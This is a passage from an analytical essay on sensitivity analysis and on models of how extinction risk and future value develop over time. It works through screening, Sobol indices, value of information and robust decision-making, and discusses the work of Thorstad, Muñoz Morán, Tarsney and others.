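The statistician Max Morris improved the test by repeating it from many starting points, which takes little computation. The analyst picks a random combination of inputs, moves one input by a fixed step and records the change in the result. She leaves that input at its new value and moves the next, until every input has moved once. Then she starts again from another random combination. Each recorded change, divided by the size of the step, is an "elementary effect". An input with large effects on average is important. If its effects vary a lot from one repetition to another, it interacts with other inputs or its effect is nonlinear.

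In the table above, making later civilisations safer lowers the relative cost by 0.213 if the present is as Arepo describes it, and by 0.234 if the present is more dangerous. The change to later civilisations is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from an interaction between the two inputs, which the first test did not detect.

Ten paths through 65 parameters take 660 runs, or 28 hours on the full calculator. Screening is most useful when a model has far too many inputs to study in depth. Barnes, Tehranchi and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Term Emission Targets Need Immediate Attention in the USA*, began with 342 uncertain inputs to a model of the American energy system. They ranked these by elementary effects in each of 48 states, kept the five most influential for each of five outputs, and studied only those further. The ranking identifies which inputs deserve attention, but it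 doesn't show which other inputs they interact with or how often a policy would outperform the alternatives. The paths can also miss a small region where the ranking reverses.

### Sampling

In Monte Carlo sampling, the analyst gives every input a probability distribution. She then draws a random value for each input and runs the model, repeating these two steps thousands of times. This gives her a distribution of results, and she can calculate the share of draws in which A beats B. The number of draws she needs for a given accuracy doesn't grow with the number of inputs. But the full calculator is too slow for thousands of draws, so an analyst would use the simple chain.

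*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) applies the method to the question of whether AI systems that help with AI research could set off a self-sustaining acceleration with no extra computer hardware or human researchers. In the model, this requires AI to improve quickly enough both in efficiency, so that the same hardware does more research, and in the range of research tasks it can do. Tadepalli scores each as a rate of return that must exceed 1, and both did in 49% of 200,000 draws.

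With that many draws, the random error in the 49% is only about a tenth of a percentage point. But the 49% is the share of draws that produce an explosion, and Tadepalli warns that this isn't the probability of one. The draws come from distributions chosen to span the published evidence, some of which differs by a factor of ten, and more draws wouldn't resolve those differences.

The analyst also has to decide which inputs move together. Suppose each of the two changes in the collapse example has a 50% chance of occurring. If they are independent, collapse work wins in 75% of draws. If they always occur together, it wins in 50%, and if they never occur together, it wins in all of them. Even drawing the inputs independently assumes an answer to a disputed question. Someone who thinks civilisation is generally fragile will expect danger both now and later, and so will consider the reversal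 unlikely. Someone who thinks survivors would learn from a collapse could easily accept both changes.

The analyst must also use the same draws for both options. In the invented comparison of programmes A and B, A won by 50 units to 30 or by 5,000 to 3,000, depending on the value of success. If the two values are equally likely and the analyst draws one separately for each programme, she will compare A's 50 with B's 3,000 a quarter of the time. She would then report that A wins only 75% of the time, even though A wins whenever both programmes are given the same value.

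### Dividing up the uncertainty

Sampling alone doesn't show which input causes the spread in the results. The mathematician Ilya Sobol' devised indices that do. If Y is the output and X is one input, the first-order index of X is:

S = Var(E[Y|X]) / Var(Y)

Here Var(Y) is the variance of the output, a measure of its spread. E[Y|X] is the average output for a given value of X while the other inputs vary. If that average changes a lot as X changes, S is close to 1. S is the share of the variance that an analyst would expect to remove by learning X exactly.

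The total-effect index also counts X's interactions with other inputs:

T = 1 − Var(E[Y | every input except X]) / Var(Y)

The total-order index of an input X is the share of the output's variance that would remain, on average, if the analyst learned the value of every other input. *Parametric Sensitivity Analysis* (2025) notes that the first-order indices can't add up to more than 1. When the inputs are independent, any shortfall from 1 is due to interactions between them.

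The four rows of the collapse example are enough to calculate the indices by hand. If each change again has a probability of one half and the changes are independent, the average relative cost is 0.52 with Arepo's figures for later civilisations and 0.30 with the safer ones. The variance of these averages is 0.0125 and the variance of all four relative costs is 0.0144. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.86. For the ranking, Y is 1 when collapse work ranks higher and 0 when it ranks lower.

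| Source of variance | Share for the relative cost | Share for the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Safety of later civilisations, alone | 0.86 | 0.33 |
| Danger in the present, alone | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| Interaction of the two | 0.002 | 0.33 |

The two inputs are equally important to the ranking, and their interaction accounts for a third of its variance. An analyst who looked only at the relative cost would conclude that the danger we face now is a minor input and that the interaction is negligible.

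The value of success, V, is a more extreme case. Estimates of it differ so much that its total-effect index would be close to 1 for the worth of a programme, but the index is 0 for a ranking in which V cancels. A funder who paid for research into V because it was the most influential input would learn a great deal about how much the programmes are worth, but nothing that helps choose between them.

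The same thing happens in Tadepalli's model. The speed of efficiency progress has a first-order index of 0.45 for whether an explosion occurs. The growth of research inputs comes next at 0.11, and none of the other four inputs exceeds 0.02. Learning the other five inputs together would remove only 24% of the variance, so the total-effect index of efficiency progress is 0.76. Much of its influence must therefore come through interactions. Fast efficiency progress causes an explosion only if capability is also growing fast enough.

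Tadepalli puts more trust in the ranking of the two returns. Efficiency has the lower return in 80% of draws, so it is the more likely bottleneck. Tadepalli calculates both returns by dividing by the growth of research inputs, using the same value for both in each draw. This growth is the second most important input for whether an explosion happens, but it doesn't affect which factor is the bottleneck because it cancels when the two returns are compared.

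Sometimes no single input contributes most of the uncertainty. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) presents nine models of AI-assisted attacks and uses a related index, which measures how far the whole distribution of risk shifts when one factor becomes known. All four factors contributed about equally, so measuring any one of them would not have resolved most of the uncertainty.

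Sobol indices take many model runs to compute. *Gaussian Process Regression for Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) states that the usual method needs (d + 2) × n runs, where d is the number of inputs and n is the size of the basic sample. For 65 parameters and a sample of 1,000, the full calculator would run for almost four months. The standard indices also assume that the inputs are independent, but the probabilities in each row of the seven-state chain must add up to 1. An analyst can avoid this problem by treating each row as a single input, but the results then don't show which transition within the row matters.

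### What it would be worth to know

The share of draws in which a programme does better can point to the wrong choice, because it counts every draw equally, however much is at stake. In an invented example with two programmes, P and Q, 10% of the draws describe worlds in which the dangers soon end and the future is very long.

| | In 90% of draws | In 10% of draws | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worth of P | 11 | 0 | 9.9 |
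| Worth of Q | 10 | 20 | 11.0 |
| Worth of the better one | 11 | 20 | 11.9 |

P does better in 90% of draws, but Q has the higher average because it does so much better in the rest. *A new approach for sample size calculation in cost-effectiveness studies* argues that the choice between medical treatments should depend only on average net benefit, whether or not the difference is statistically significant.

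Still, Q has the higher average only if the chance of the rare worlds is above 1 in 21, or about 4.8%. In a model of long-run survival, the 10% chance is itself a guess, so the funder needs to see how often each option wins and by how much before deciding how far to trust the average.

The bottom row of the table leads to the expected value of perfect information:

E[max U] − max E[U]

U is the value of an option. The first term, 11.9 here, is what the funder would get on average if she learned the truth before choosing. The second is the 11 she gets by choosing Q now. The difference is 0.9. If the research comes out of the same budget, even a perfect answer is worth spending no more than 7.6% of it, since 11.9 × (1 − 0.076) is about 11.

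*A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* explains the idea behind the formula, which is that information is valuable only if it changes the decision. *Cost-Effectiveness of App-Guided Self-Management for Posttraumatic Stress* applies the formula to a Swedish treatment app, assuming 988 users a year for five years, and treats the result as the most that further research could be worth.

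In the collapse example, collapse work has an average worth of 0.83 across the four rows and extinction work has 0.54, so a funder with no further information should choose collapse work. Perfect information would change her choice only in the last row, where she would gain 0.025. That row has a one-in-four chance, so the information is worth 0.006, less than 1% of the 0.83 she expects without it. Learning just one of the two inputs would be worth nothing, because collapse work has the higher average whichever value that input takes.

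So an input can have a large Sobol index for the ranking and still not be worth studying. The reversal is real, but the options are nearly tied where it happens, and a funder who gets it wrong loses very little. (These values are also upper limits. No research programme can find out exactly how safe a rebuilt civilisation would be.)

### Finding the scenarios in which a policy fails

All these calculations of averages and shares need probabilities, which may be what people disagree about. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND, an American policy research institute, developed robust decision-making for such cases. In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025), Lempert argues that advice based on predictions can undermine trust and lead to bad decisions when surprises are certain. In *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (2025), he describes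 the alternative as stress-testing strategies against a great many plausible futures.

The analyst starts with a proposed policy and a definition of failure, such as missing a target or doing much worse than a rival policy. She runs the policy through thousands of combinations of inputs without first deciding how likely they are. She then looks for a simple description of the combinations in which it fails, often with an algorithm that searches for a few limits on the inputs that enclose most of the failures. She revises the policy to deal with those failures and tests it again. People consider probabilities late, if at all, when they discuss whether the remaining failures are likely enough to worry about.

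In the collapse example, collapse work ranks below extinction work whenever survivors would have more than 74% of our own chance of success. Arepo's inputs put this figure at 44%, and making both changes raises it to 75%. Three of the six people who filled in the chain put it above 80%. They and the other three can now debate this one fraction instead of 16 probabilities.

Revising the policy is harder. Many users of the method write plans that change course when an agreed sign appears, but any sign of how well a rebuilt civilisation is doing will come much too late. A funder would do better to look for a programme that helps in both regions, such as one that reduces the chance of both collapse and extinction by making nuclear war less likely.

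The method needs many runs, which is a problem for slow models. Burton, Nijsse and Salter (2025), in *Policy Robustness & Uncertainty in Model-based Decision Support for the Energy Transition*, avoided this problem by using emulators, which are fast statistical approximations trained on a slow model's results. Their study follows much the same steps as robust decision-making, though they don't call it that. Their model of the world's power sector had 30 uncertain inputs. They ran it 500 times with combinations spread evenly across the ranges, used 400 of the runs to train the emulators and kept 100 to check them. They could then use the emulators to test each set of policies on 20,000 samples.

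Under current policy, the model's power-sector emissions for India in 2050 ranged from 0 to 5,500 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. A partial phase-out, which halves the new fossil-fuel plants investors would otherwise build, narrowed the range to 0 to 3,000 million. A package of subsidies and a carbon price met the 2030 targets for emissions and renewable energy in more than 60% of runs only under a narrow set of favourable conditions, including low demand growth and cheap finance. Packages with a partial phase-out did much better if developers could build plants and connect them to the grid quickly. When building and connection were slow, the two targets were rarely met under any package. Burton and colleagues therefore recommend combining phase-outs with measures to shorten these delays, which is the kind of revision Lempert has in mind.

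An emulator could also make Arepo's full calculator usable. Five hundred runs to train it would take about 21 hours, though with 65 parameters it might need more runs. However, an emulator reproduces the original model's errors and adds small ones of its own. The added errors might not matter for a preindustrial collapse, but they would be larger than the calculator's estimates for events as small as saving one life.

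Applications to AI are mostly still proposals. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) suggests that governments use robust decision-making to choose which emergency capabilities to build, favouring those that are useful in many futures or that protect against the worst ones at low cost. A project proposal on the forum LessWrong, *tactical and operational exploratory modeling for ai*, recommends that think tanks test their plans on tens of thousands of generated scenarios. It compares ordinary scenario planning to preparing for a game of Othello by predicting the opponent's most likely moves, which becomes useless as soon as the opponent makes an unexpected one. A player could instead test a general strategy on a huge number of games, find that it fails mainly in the endgame, and prepare a different strategy for that stage. The proposal's author knew of nobody using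 this approach for AI governance.

A simulated AI crisis is only as good as the modeller's idea of what governments and companies would do, whereas simulated Othello games are real games because the rules are fixed. The analyst must also decide what counts as robust, and *Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines* (2026) lists this ambiguity among the method's limits. Preferring the policy that succeeds in the largest share of scenarios in effect treats the scenarios as equally likely, which brings back the probabilities the analyst was trying to avoid.

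### Who chose the ranges

Every test in this section takes the ranges as given. In the collapse example, each change shifted 0.1 of probability. If the analyst had shifted only 0.09 each time, the relative cost with both changes would have been 0.28 instead of 0.25, and collapse work would have ranked first in all four rows. She could have called the ranking robust, and her results would not have shown how close it was to reversing.

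Sensitivity auditing examines such choices. Saltelli and colleagues describe it as an extension of sensitivity analysis for models with political consequences, where the analyst must check whether anyone has inflated or deflated the uncertainties. Someone who wants a policy approved has a reason to narrow the ranges, while someone who wants to delay a regulation has a reason to widen them until the model supports no conclusion. Saltelli and colleagues cite Funtowicz and Ravetz's harsh definition of pseudo-science as work in which "uncertainties in inputs must be suppressed lest outputs become indeterminate". An auditor also asks who built the model, who paid for it, which assumptions the modeller left unstated, and whether the model addresses the right problem.

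The range chosen for an input can unintentionally distort results. Barnes and colleagues found that energy costs in some states depended heavily on renewable power requirements. They note that this is partly because they varied the requirements from nothing to the full target. Burton and colleagues set wide ranges for how much a solar or wind farm's earnings fall as more farms are built, because there was little evidence outside Europe and the United States. They acknowledge that wide ranges may exaggerate how much strict policies improve robustness, but they reached similar conclusions when they repeated part of their analysis with a narrower range.

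In Tadepalli's model, the first-order index for how fast AI systems are progressing to longer tasks rounds to 0.00, which suggests that this input hardly matters. Its range comes from the trend since 2023, in which task length doubled every 131 days, with an uncertainty of 107 to 161 days. From 2019 to 2025, the doubling time was 196 days, which falls outside that range. Tadepalli prefers the recent trend because it covers the years in which people have used leading AI systems for research. That is reasonable, but the index measures only the effect of variation within the range, so it can't show how much the choice of trend matters.

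The choice probably makes little difference to the ranking here. With the slower trend and Tadepalli's central values for everything else, the return on capability falls from 3.45 to about 2.3, which is still more than twice the return on efficiency. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends that independent groups stress-test influential models of AI progress in this way. Tadepalli has published the code, so an outsider can widen the range and rerun all 200,000 draws.

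## Changing how risk and value develop over time

Widening the input ranges tests the numbers in a model but not its structure. The seven-state chain, for example, treats an interstellar civilisation as permanently safe, so no choice of inputs can represent the view that the danger will never end. That view requires a different model, and changing the model can change a result much more than changing the inputs.

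### If the risk never falls

Ord devised the simplest alternative, and Adamczewski and Thorstad extended it. Every century of human existence has the same value v, and every century carries the same risk r of extinction, after which nothing of value happens. Humanity survives i centuries with probability (1 − r)^i, so the expected value of the future is:

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

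As Thorstad points out in *High risk, low reward*, a risk of 20% per century makes the whole future worth only four centuries like this one, while a risk of 0.1% makes it worth nearly a thousand.

Now suppose that some action cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leaves later centuries alone. It saves humanity with probability fr. If it does, humanity gets the present century, worth v, and the future after it, worth v(1 − r)/r, which add up to v/r. The action is therefore worth:

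fr × v/r = fv

The value of cutting risk by a given percentage does not depend on how high the risk is to begin with. A 10% cut is worth a tenth of a century whether it lowers the risk from 20% to 18% or from 0.2% to 0.18%. A higher risk makes humanity more likely to need saving but shortens the future it can expect if saved, and the two effects offset each other exactly. In this model, a high risk of extinction is therefore no reason to spend more on preventing it, although people who think extinction is likely usually treat it as one.

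Higher risk becomes a reason to spend less if the action removes a fixed amount of risk instead of a fixed fraction. Reducing the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth 0.001v/r, which is half a century of value if r is 0.2% but only half a year if r is 20%.

The formula also implies that even eliminating this century's risk is worth no more than v, the value of one extra century. Cutting the risk in every future century helps more, but not much if the risk is high. Thorstad calculates that a permanent 10% cut from a risk of 20% is worth five-ninths of a century, and a permanent 90% cut is worth 45 centuries. He concludes that people who think the risk is high will struggle to show that reducing it has astronomical value, unless they expect it to fall later.

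### If the danger passes

Suppose that the risk stays at r for this century and the next, then drops to a lower level L for good. An action that saves humanity this century now buys the present century, a (1 − r) chance of getting through the next, and after that a long future whose length depends on L. In centuries of value, the action is worth:

fr × (1 + (1 − r)/L)

With r = 20% and f = 10%, reducing extinction risk is worth 1.6 centuries if L is 1% and 16 if L is 0.1%, compared with 0.1 under constant risk. If a rival programme is worth one century, reducing extinction risk is the better choice only if L is below about 1.6%. A funder who knew r and f exactly would still need a view on dangers several centuries away to rank the two programmes.

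The length of the dangerous period matters as much as the level of risk after it. The table uses Thorstad's general formula to show the value, in centuries, of a 10% cut in this century's risk. In the cases where the risk falls, it falls to 0.1%.

| Risk per century now | Risk never falls | Risk falls after 2 centuries | Risk falls after 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.1 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 20% | 0.1 | 16.0 | 0.4 |
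| 50% | 0.1 | 25.1 | 0.1 |

As the columns show, a higher risk today doesn't change the value of the cut if the risk never falls, raises that value if the danger is short, and lowers it if the danger is long. So two people who agree that humanity is in great danger can disagree about whether this strengthens the case for reducing the risk.

Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20% chance of dying every day, one for a weekend and the other for a year. It makes sense for the first to put a lot of effort into surviving, but the second will almost certainly die whatever they do and would do better to enjoy the time they have. With a 20% risk per century and L at 0.1%, the rival worth one century is the better option if the dangerous period lasts 15 centuries or more.

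### Whether the risk will fall far enough

The risk per century has to fall by a factor of 200 to get from 20% to 0.1%. Thorstad doubts that anyone has given a good reason to expect this. People think the risk is high because new technology is so destructive, and future technology will probably be even more powerful. He examines three reasons to think humanity will nevertheless become safe.

Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser. Ord compares humanity to a young person who will acquire virtues such as patience and unity with age. Thorstad replies that neither explains why this should happen or how it would reduce the risk so much. Unity would help because a world government would care about everyone's survival, while a national government cares mainly about its own people's. But two countries each contain more than 15% of the world's population, so a world government would care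 about fewer than seven times as many people as either of their governments does now. And voters might well reject a government that was much more patient than they were.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument is more detailed, and Thorstad considers it among the best. In Aschenbrenner's economic model, society divides its workers between producing goods, C, and producing safety, H. The risk at a given time is:

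risk = δ × C^ε × H^(−β)

Here δ, ε and β are positive constants, so more goods raise the risk and more safety lowers it. As people get richer, extra goods add less to their lives and they have more to lose from dying. If society allocates its workers optimally, it moves more and more of them into safety work, and under a range of conditions the risk falls towards zero. Economists have suggested that pollution follows a similar path, rising as poor countries industrialise and falling once they are rich.

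Thorstad objects that most of the risk people worry about comes from new technology, such as AI and engineered pathogens, and has little to do with the quantity of goods. Safety research can also create danger. Technology for deflecting asteroids could protect the Earth, but someone could use it to steer an asteroid towards us, and Ord himself thinks developing it would be a bad idea. Society also doesn't allocate its workers optimally, because each country would rather let the others pay for safety and politicians face elections every few years.

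The other hope is that humanity will spread to other planets. This would protect it from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts the total existential risk from natural causes over the next century at one in 10,000, compared with one in six for all existential risks. Thorstad finds it hard to imagine a superintelligent machine that could take over the Earth but not a small colony on Mars.

A defender of space settlement can reply that the case gets stronger as the number of settlements grows. If each settlement has its own risk of destruction, every new one reduces the chance that all of them fail together, as in Arepo's full calculator. For the total risk to stay constant, some danger would have to be able to destroy an interstellar civilisation as easily as one on a single planet. Thorstad grants that distance might protect people spread across many star systems, but he expects settling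 them to take many millennia. At a risk of 20% per century, humanity has a 0.0014% chance of lasting 50 centuries. So space settlement could make the future safe and still add little to the value of acting now, unless the risk before settlement is much lower than 20% or settlement comes much sooner than he expects.

Thorstad leaves out an argument that many people worried about AI would put first, which is that advanced AI might end the dangerous period, for example by giving one institution enough control to manage every other risk. He says the questions are too difficult for a single paper. This is a big gap, because if AI is the main danger and also what ends the dangerous period, that period could be very short.

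One can also reply that a funder only needs to think the fall in risk is possible, even if they don't expect it. Suppose the funder gives some probability to the risk dropping to 0.1% after two centuries, and otherwise expects it to stay at 20%. Work on extinction beats the rival worth one century if that probability is above 5.7%. If the risk would instead drop to 0.01%, a probability of 0.6% is enough. Thorstad's objections could persuade the funder that the fall is unlikely without bringing the probability down that far. However, the lower the assumed final risk, the smaller the probability required, until the ranking depends on a scenario that the funder thinks almost certainly won't happen.

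### If each century is worth more than the last

The assumption of constant value is as debatable as that of constant risk, since later centuries may contain more people with better lives. If the value of a century grows in proportion to the number of centuries from now, cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth fv/r under constant risk. If value grows with the square of that number, the cut is worth fv(2 − r)/r². Thorstad also considers cubic growth, which might describe a civilisation spreading through space in all directions at a steady speed. The table gives his results for a 10% cut, in units of the present century's value.

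| Growth of value | r = 20% | r = 2% | r = 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Linear | 0.5 | 5 | 50 |
| Quadratic | 4.5 | 495 | 49,950 |
| Cubic | 60.5 | 73,505 | 75 million |

Growth increases the value of the cut in every column, but much more when the risk is low, because humanity is then more likely to survive into the valuable later centuries. Faster growth therefore makes a high estimate of the risk more damaging to the case for reducing it. Thorstad adds that the population is projected to shrink, and that cubic growth would add much less if the expansion into space started late.

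If value grows exponentially, so that each century is worth a fixed multiple of the one before, the total is infinite whenever that multiple is at least 1/(1 − r). At a risk of 20%, this requires growth of only 25% per century, or about 0.2% a year. Thorstad rejects such growth as implausible over such long periods. An income of $12,000 growing at 2.1% a year would exceed $10^100 within 110 centuries. Even so, a modest-looking growth rate chosen without much thought could determine the result of the comparison.

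*The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, Muñoz Morán's 2023 report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, extends the model to many more combinations. It uses years instead of centuries and allows a different risk each year. In one example, the risk is 0.2229% a year for the first century (20% over the whole century), then 0.01% a year until the world ends after 10,000 years. In that case, halving the risk for the first five years is worth 28.6 years of a world like today's.

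His main results cover four patterns of risk. The risk stays constant, drops after one dangerous period, drops but returns for a second dangerous period, or decays gradually towards a minimum. He combines each pattern with five paths for value: constant, linear, quadratic, cubic and logistic. The logistic path rises almost exponentially before levelling off at a ceiling. The table gives the value of cutting the risk by one part in 10,000 for five years. The unit is a year of the world in 2023, which he takes to be eight billion people living at 85% of full health.

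| Pattern of risk | Constant value | Linear | Quadratic | Cubic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.0005 | 0.0027 | 0.025 | 0.34 | 180 |
| One dangerous period | 0.0089 | 0.91 | 182 | 54,600 | 8,620 |
| Two dangerous periods | 0.0073 | 0.74 | 147 | 44,100 | 6,990 |
| Decaying | 0.0005 | 0.0031 | 0.033 | 0.56 | 203 |

The action is the same in all 20 cases, but the largest figure is about a hundred million times the smallest. In eight cases, the action is worth more than a rival programme worth one year. The large figures occur only if value explodes early, as on the logistic path, or if the danger passes and value keeps growing quickly.

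The two choices also interact. Replacing constant risk with a single dangerous period multiplies the result by about 18 if value is constant, by about 48 if it is logistic, and by about 160,000 if it is cubic. Under constant risk, the logistic path makes the action worth about 500 times as much as the cubic path does, but with a single dangerous period the cubic path gives the larger result. Adding a second dangerous period lowers the results by only about a fifth. (Muñoz Morán's text says that, with one dangerous period, cubic growth makes the action 11 million times as valuable as constant value does, but the figures in his own table give about six million.)

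He also proves that the value is finite in all these cases if the risk never falls to zero. Rethink Priorities' summary, *How bad would human extinction be?*, infers from this that a minuscule probability of any one scenario can't overshadow the rest, but that doesn't follow. A one-in-a-million chance of a single dangerous period with cubic growth would contribute 0.055 by itself, about a hundred times the 0.0005 from constant risk and constant value. The summary's more cautious conclusion, that the vast values appear only in certain scenarios and depend on many assumptions, is sounder.

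### If the effect fades

The calculations so far mostly assume that an action works fully for a fixed time and then stops. In Muñoz Morán's examples, a law restricting the computing power available for AI might last five years, until a new government repealed it, whereas a shield against asteroids might work for thousands of years. He tried durations of 1, 5, 50, 500 and 2,000 years. With constant risk and value, increasing the duration from one year to 50 multiplies the action's value by 47, but increasing it from 50 to 2,000 multiplies it by only about nine.

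With one dangerous period and constant value, the second increase is only 3.5-fold, presumably because most of the danger is over by then. The scenario with two dangerous periods gives slightly lower results for durations up to 500 years but higher ones for 2,000, since an effect that lasts that long is still present when the danger returns. Muñoz Morán suspects that few actions will have effects beyond 50 years, partly because politics and technology change and partly because someone else would probably have done something similar later.

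Many effects would weaken gradually instead of stopping. In the constant-risk model, a cut of f in the risk of the jth century from now, counting this one as the first, is worth f(1 − r)^(j − 1) × v, because humanity has to survive until then to benefit. Suppose that the cut keeps only a fraction d of its strength from one century to the next. For small cuts, adding up the centuries gives approximately:

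fv / (1 − d(1 − r))

The table shows how many times as valuable this is as a cut that lasts for one century.

| Risk per century | No fading | Fades 1% per century | Fades 10% per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| 2% | 50 | 34 | 8.5 |
| 0.2% | 500 | 83 | 9.8 |
| 0.02% | 5,000 | 98 | 10 |

At a risk of 20% per century, fading hardly matters, since humanity probably won't last long enough for much of the effect to fade. At 0.2%, losing 1% of the effect per century removes five-sixths of the value. However low the risk, the multiple can't exceed 100 if the effect fades by 1% per century, or 10 if it fades by 10%. So anyone who thinks the risk is low and defends the value of permanent institutions also has to believe that they will be permanent, or very nearly so, though few institutions have lasted even ten centuries.

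Most of this difficulty disappears if the dangerous period is short, because humanity then needs the protection only until the danger has passed. In the earlier example, where the risk dropped to 0.1% after two centuries, the action was worth 16 centuries even though it lowered the risk only in the first century.

### If later events wash out the difference

An unrelated event can also end an action's effect, so that the state of the world no longer depends on whether we took it. Suppose a programme prevents a nuclear war that would have killed everyone, but an asteroid kills everyone a thousand years later. From then on, the programme makes no difference. It would also stop making a difference if, without it, another intelligent species would eventually have evolved to take our place. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney (2020) builds a model around such events, which he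 calls exogenous nullifying events.

Tarsney compares two ways of spending $1 million. Giving the money to people in extreme poverty is worth 3,000 quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs, where one QALY is a year of life in full health. Spending it on existential risk raises the chance that civilisation still exists in a thousand years by p. If resets happen at a yearly rate r, the chance that none has occurred t years after that is e^(−rt). The value of the second option is:

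p × ∫ (value on Earth + value from settled stars at time t) × e^(−rt) dt

The integral adds up the value year by year, giving less weight to years in which a reset has probably already happened.

To estimate p, Tarsney assumes that humanity could raise its chance of survival by at least one percentage point if everyone worked on nothing else for the next thousand years. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so p is 2 × 10^(−14). He calls this an extremely conservative lower bound, and he is similarly cautious about most other inputs because he wants to know whether the case for longtermism holds under unfavourable assumptions.

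In his main scenario, humanity starts to settle other stars a thousand years from now, expanding at a tenth of the speed of light, and each star supports an average of 300 million people. In his other scenario, humanity stays on Earth and stops growing. The table shows the value of the existential-risk grant as a multiple of the value of the cash transfers. The last column counts only Earth, using his figure of six billion QALYs a year.

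| Resets per year | Worth if humanity settles the stars | Worth if humanity stays on Earth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.000004 | 0.000004 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.00004 |
| 0.000182 | 1 | 0.0002 |
| 0.0001 | 11 | 0.0004 |
| 0.00001 | 111,000 | 0.004 |
| 0.000001 | 158 million | 0.04 |

If the model includes space settlement, the two options tie at 0.000182 resets a year, or about one every 5,500 years. Below that rate, a tenfold fall in the rate raises the value of the grant by a factor of about 10,000, because humanity has time to reach many more stars. Without settlement, the same fall raises the value only tenfold, and the grant is the better option only if resets happen less than once every 25 million years. Including settlement therefore raises the switching value by a factor of more than 4,000.

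Tarsney doesn't think anyone can estimate the rate of resets well. The rate includes the chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe if we were gone, which depends partly on how often intelligent life arises. Plausible estimates of that frequency differ by more than 200 orders of magnitude. He considers a rate of 0.000182 a year high for the distant future but within the range of reasonable speculation. If today's risk were 20% per century and stayed there, the rate would be about 0.0022 a year, and the cash transfers would be better by a factor of about 16,000.

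Even at a high reset rate, the existential-risk grant can have a higher expected value than the cash if there is a small chance of a much larger future. Tarsney's example is a civilisation that builds Dyson spheres, machinery that surrounds each star to capture its energy, and uses that energy to run simulated minds. Bostrom estimates that an average star could then support 10^25 happy lives at a time. At 0.001 resets a year, the grant is worth only a thousandth as much as the cash if the settlers live like us. A one-in-a-billion chance of Dyson spheres raises its expected value to about 3,700 times that of the cash. The chance that the grant saves a civilisation that goes on to build Dyson spheres is about 2 in 10^23.

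Tarsney finds that longtermism looks robust for someone who maximises expected value and doesn't mind relying on minuscule probabilities. If they are unwilling to rely on such probabilities, the case for longtermism may depend on claims about the future that are plausible but far from obvious. So the ranking can be robust across a wide range of inputs and still depend on an outcome that the funder will almost certainly never help to bring about.

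### Objections to Tarsney's model

Friedman, Woodworth and Lonsberry published a critique of a later version of the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2022. That version compares the grant with a better use of the money that is worth 10,000 QALYs. They put the break-even rates at roughly one reset in 10,000 years with settlement and one in a hundred million years without it.

Friedman and colleagues object that the resets begin only after a thousand years. Someone who doubts that we can predict the effects of our actions even ten years ahead won't accept a model that assumes an effect lasting a thousand. Tarsney could answer that p, which is tiny, already includes the difficulty of lasting that long. But he gets p by imagining the whole of humanity working together for a thousand years and then taking a proportional share. Friedman and colleagues point out that people working in year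 500 would know far more about the threats they face than a funder does today, and that a funder might make things worse. They would prefer resets to start immediately. They also note that the model ignores effects that fade without any outside event, such as lessons about avoiding war that one generation of leaders learns and the next forgets.

Another objection concerns very bad futures. Tarsney allows for uncertainty by setting minimum probabilities for favourable possibilities, including one in a million for Dyson-sphere civilisations. He assumes that the less productive possibilities for each star have an expected value of at least zero. Friedman and colleagues object that a civilisation could also fill its machines with suffering minds, or take factory farming to other planets. In their units, an ordinary settled star is worth 10^4 a year and a star full of suffering is worth −10^20,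 so the second would cancel the first even if it were 10^16 times less likely (they say 10^14, which doesn't match their figures). They don't think this changes Tarsney's conclusion, since the good extremes may outweigh the bad ones, but it means that tiny probabilities can determine the sign of the result as well as its size.

They also argue that few people really accept decisions based on such probabilities. If a one-in-a-billion chance of Dyson spheres should guide a charity, so should a stranger's offer to use magical powers to create any number of happy lives in exchange for your wallet. The stranger can always promise enough lives to make up for how unlikely the claim is. A funder who turns down the stranger but acts on the chance of Dyson spheres needs some reason beyond expected value for treating the two differently.

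They think many people support work on existential risk for a simpler reason, believing that catastrophe is likely and that they can do something about it soon. Tarsney himself cites an estimate by Benjamin Todd that implies a p of at least 10^(−7) for $1 million, about five million times his own figure. Friedman and colleagues observe that the seven billion people then alive had a median age of about 30 and could expect to live to about 70. Saving them all would therefore preserve around 280 billion QALYs (they give 28 billion, apparently by mistake). A 10^(−7) chance of doing so is worth 28,000 QALYs, more than either version of the rival grant, even if no one else is ever born. The ranking therefore depends on assumptions about the stars, the resets and the shape of the future if p is as low as Tarsney's figure, but not if it is as high as Todd's.

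### If other work also lasts for ever

Tarsney's comparison assumes that the benefits of giving money to the poor end in the near future. In 2025, Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden challenged the idea that only work on extinction has permanent effects. They found that in standard population models, work on extinction is not uniquely cost-effective.

Two textbook models show how this can happen. In one, the population grows or shrinks at a fixed rate, whatever its size. If the population is eight billion, a programme that saves 200 children makes every later generation larger by 1 part in 40 million, because the children grow up and have descendants. Reducing the chance of extinction by 1 in 40 million raises the expected size of every later generation by the same proportion. If more people living good lives is better, the two programmes are equally valuable in the long run, however long the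 future lasts, so the funder can choose the cheaper one.

In the other model, the population returns to a ceiling that depends on land and other resources. Saving 200 children now makes no lasting difference to its size, since it would have reached the ceiling anyway. But preventing permanent damage to farmland raises the ceiling. If the ceiling is 1 in 40 million higher forever, this again matches reducing the chance of extinction by 1 in 40 million.

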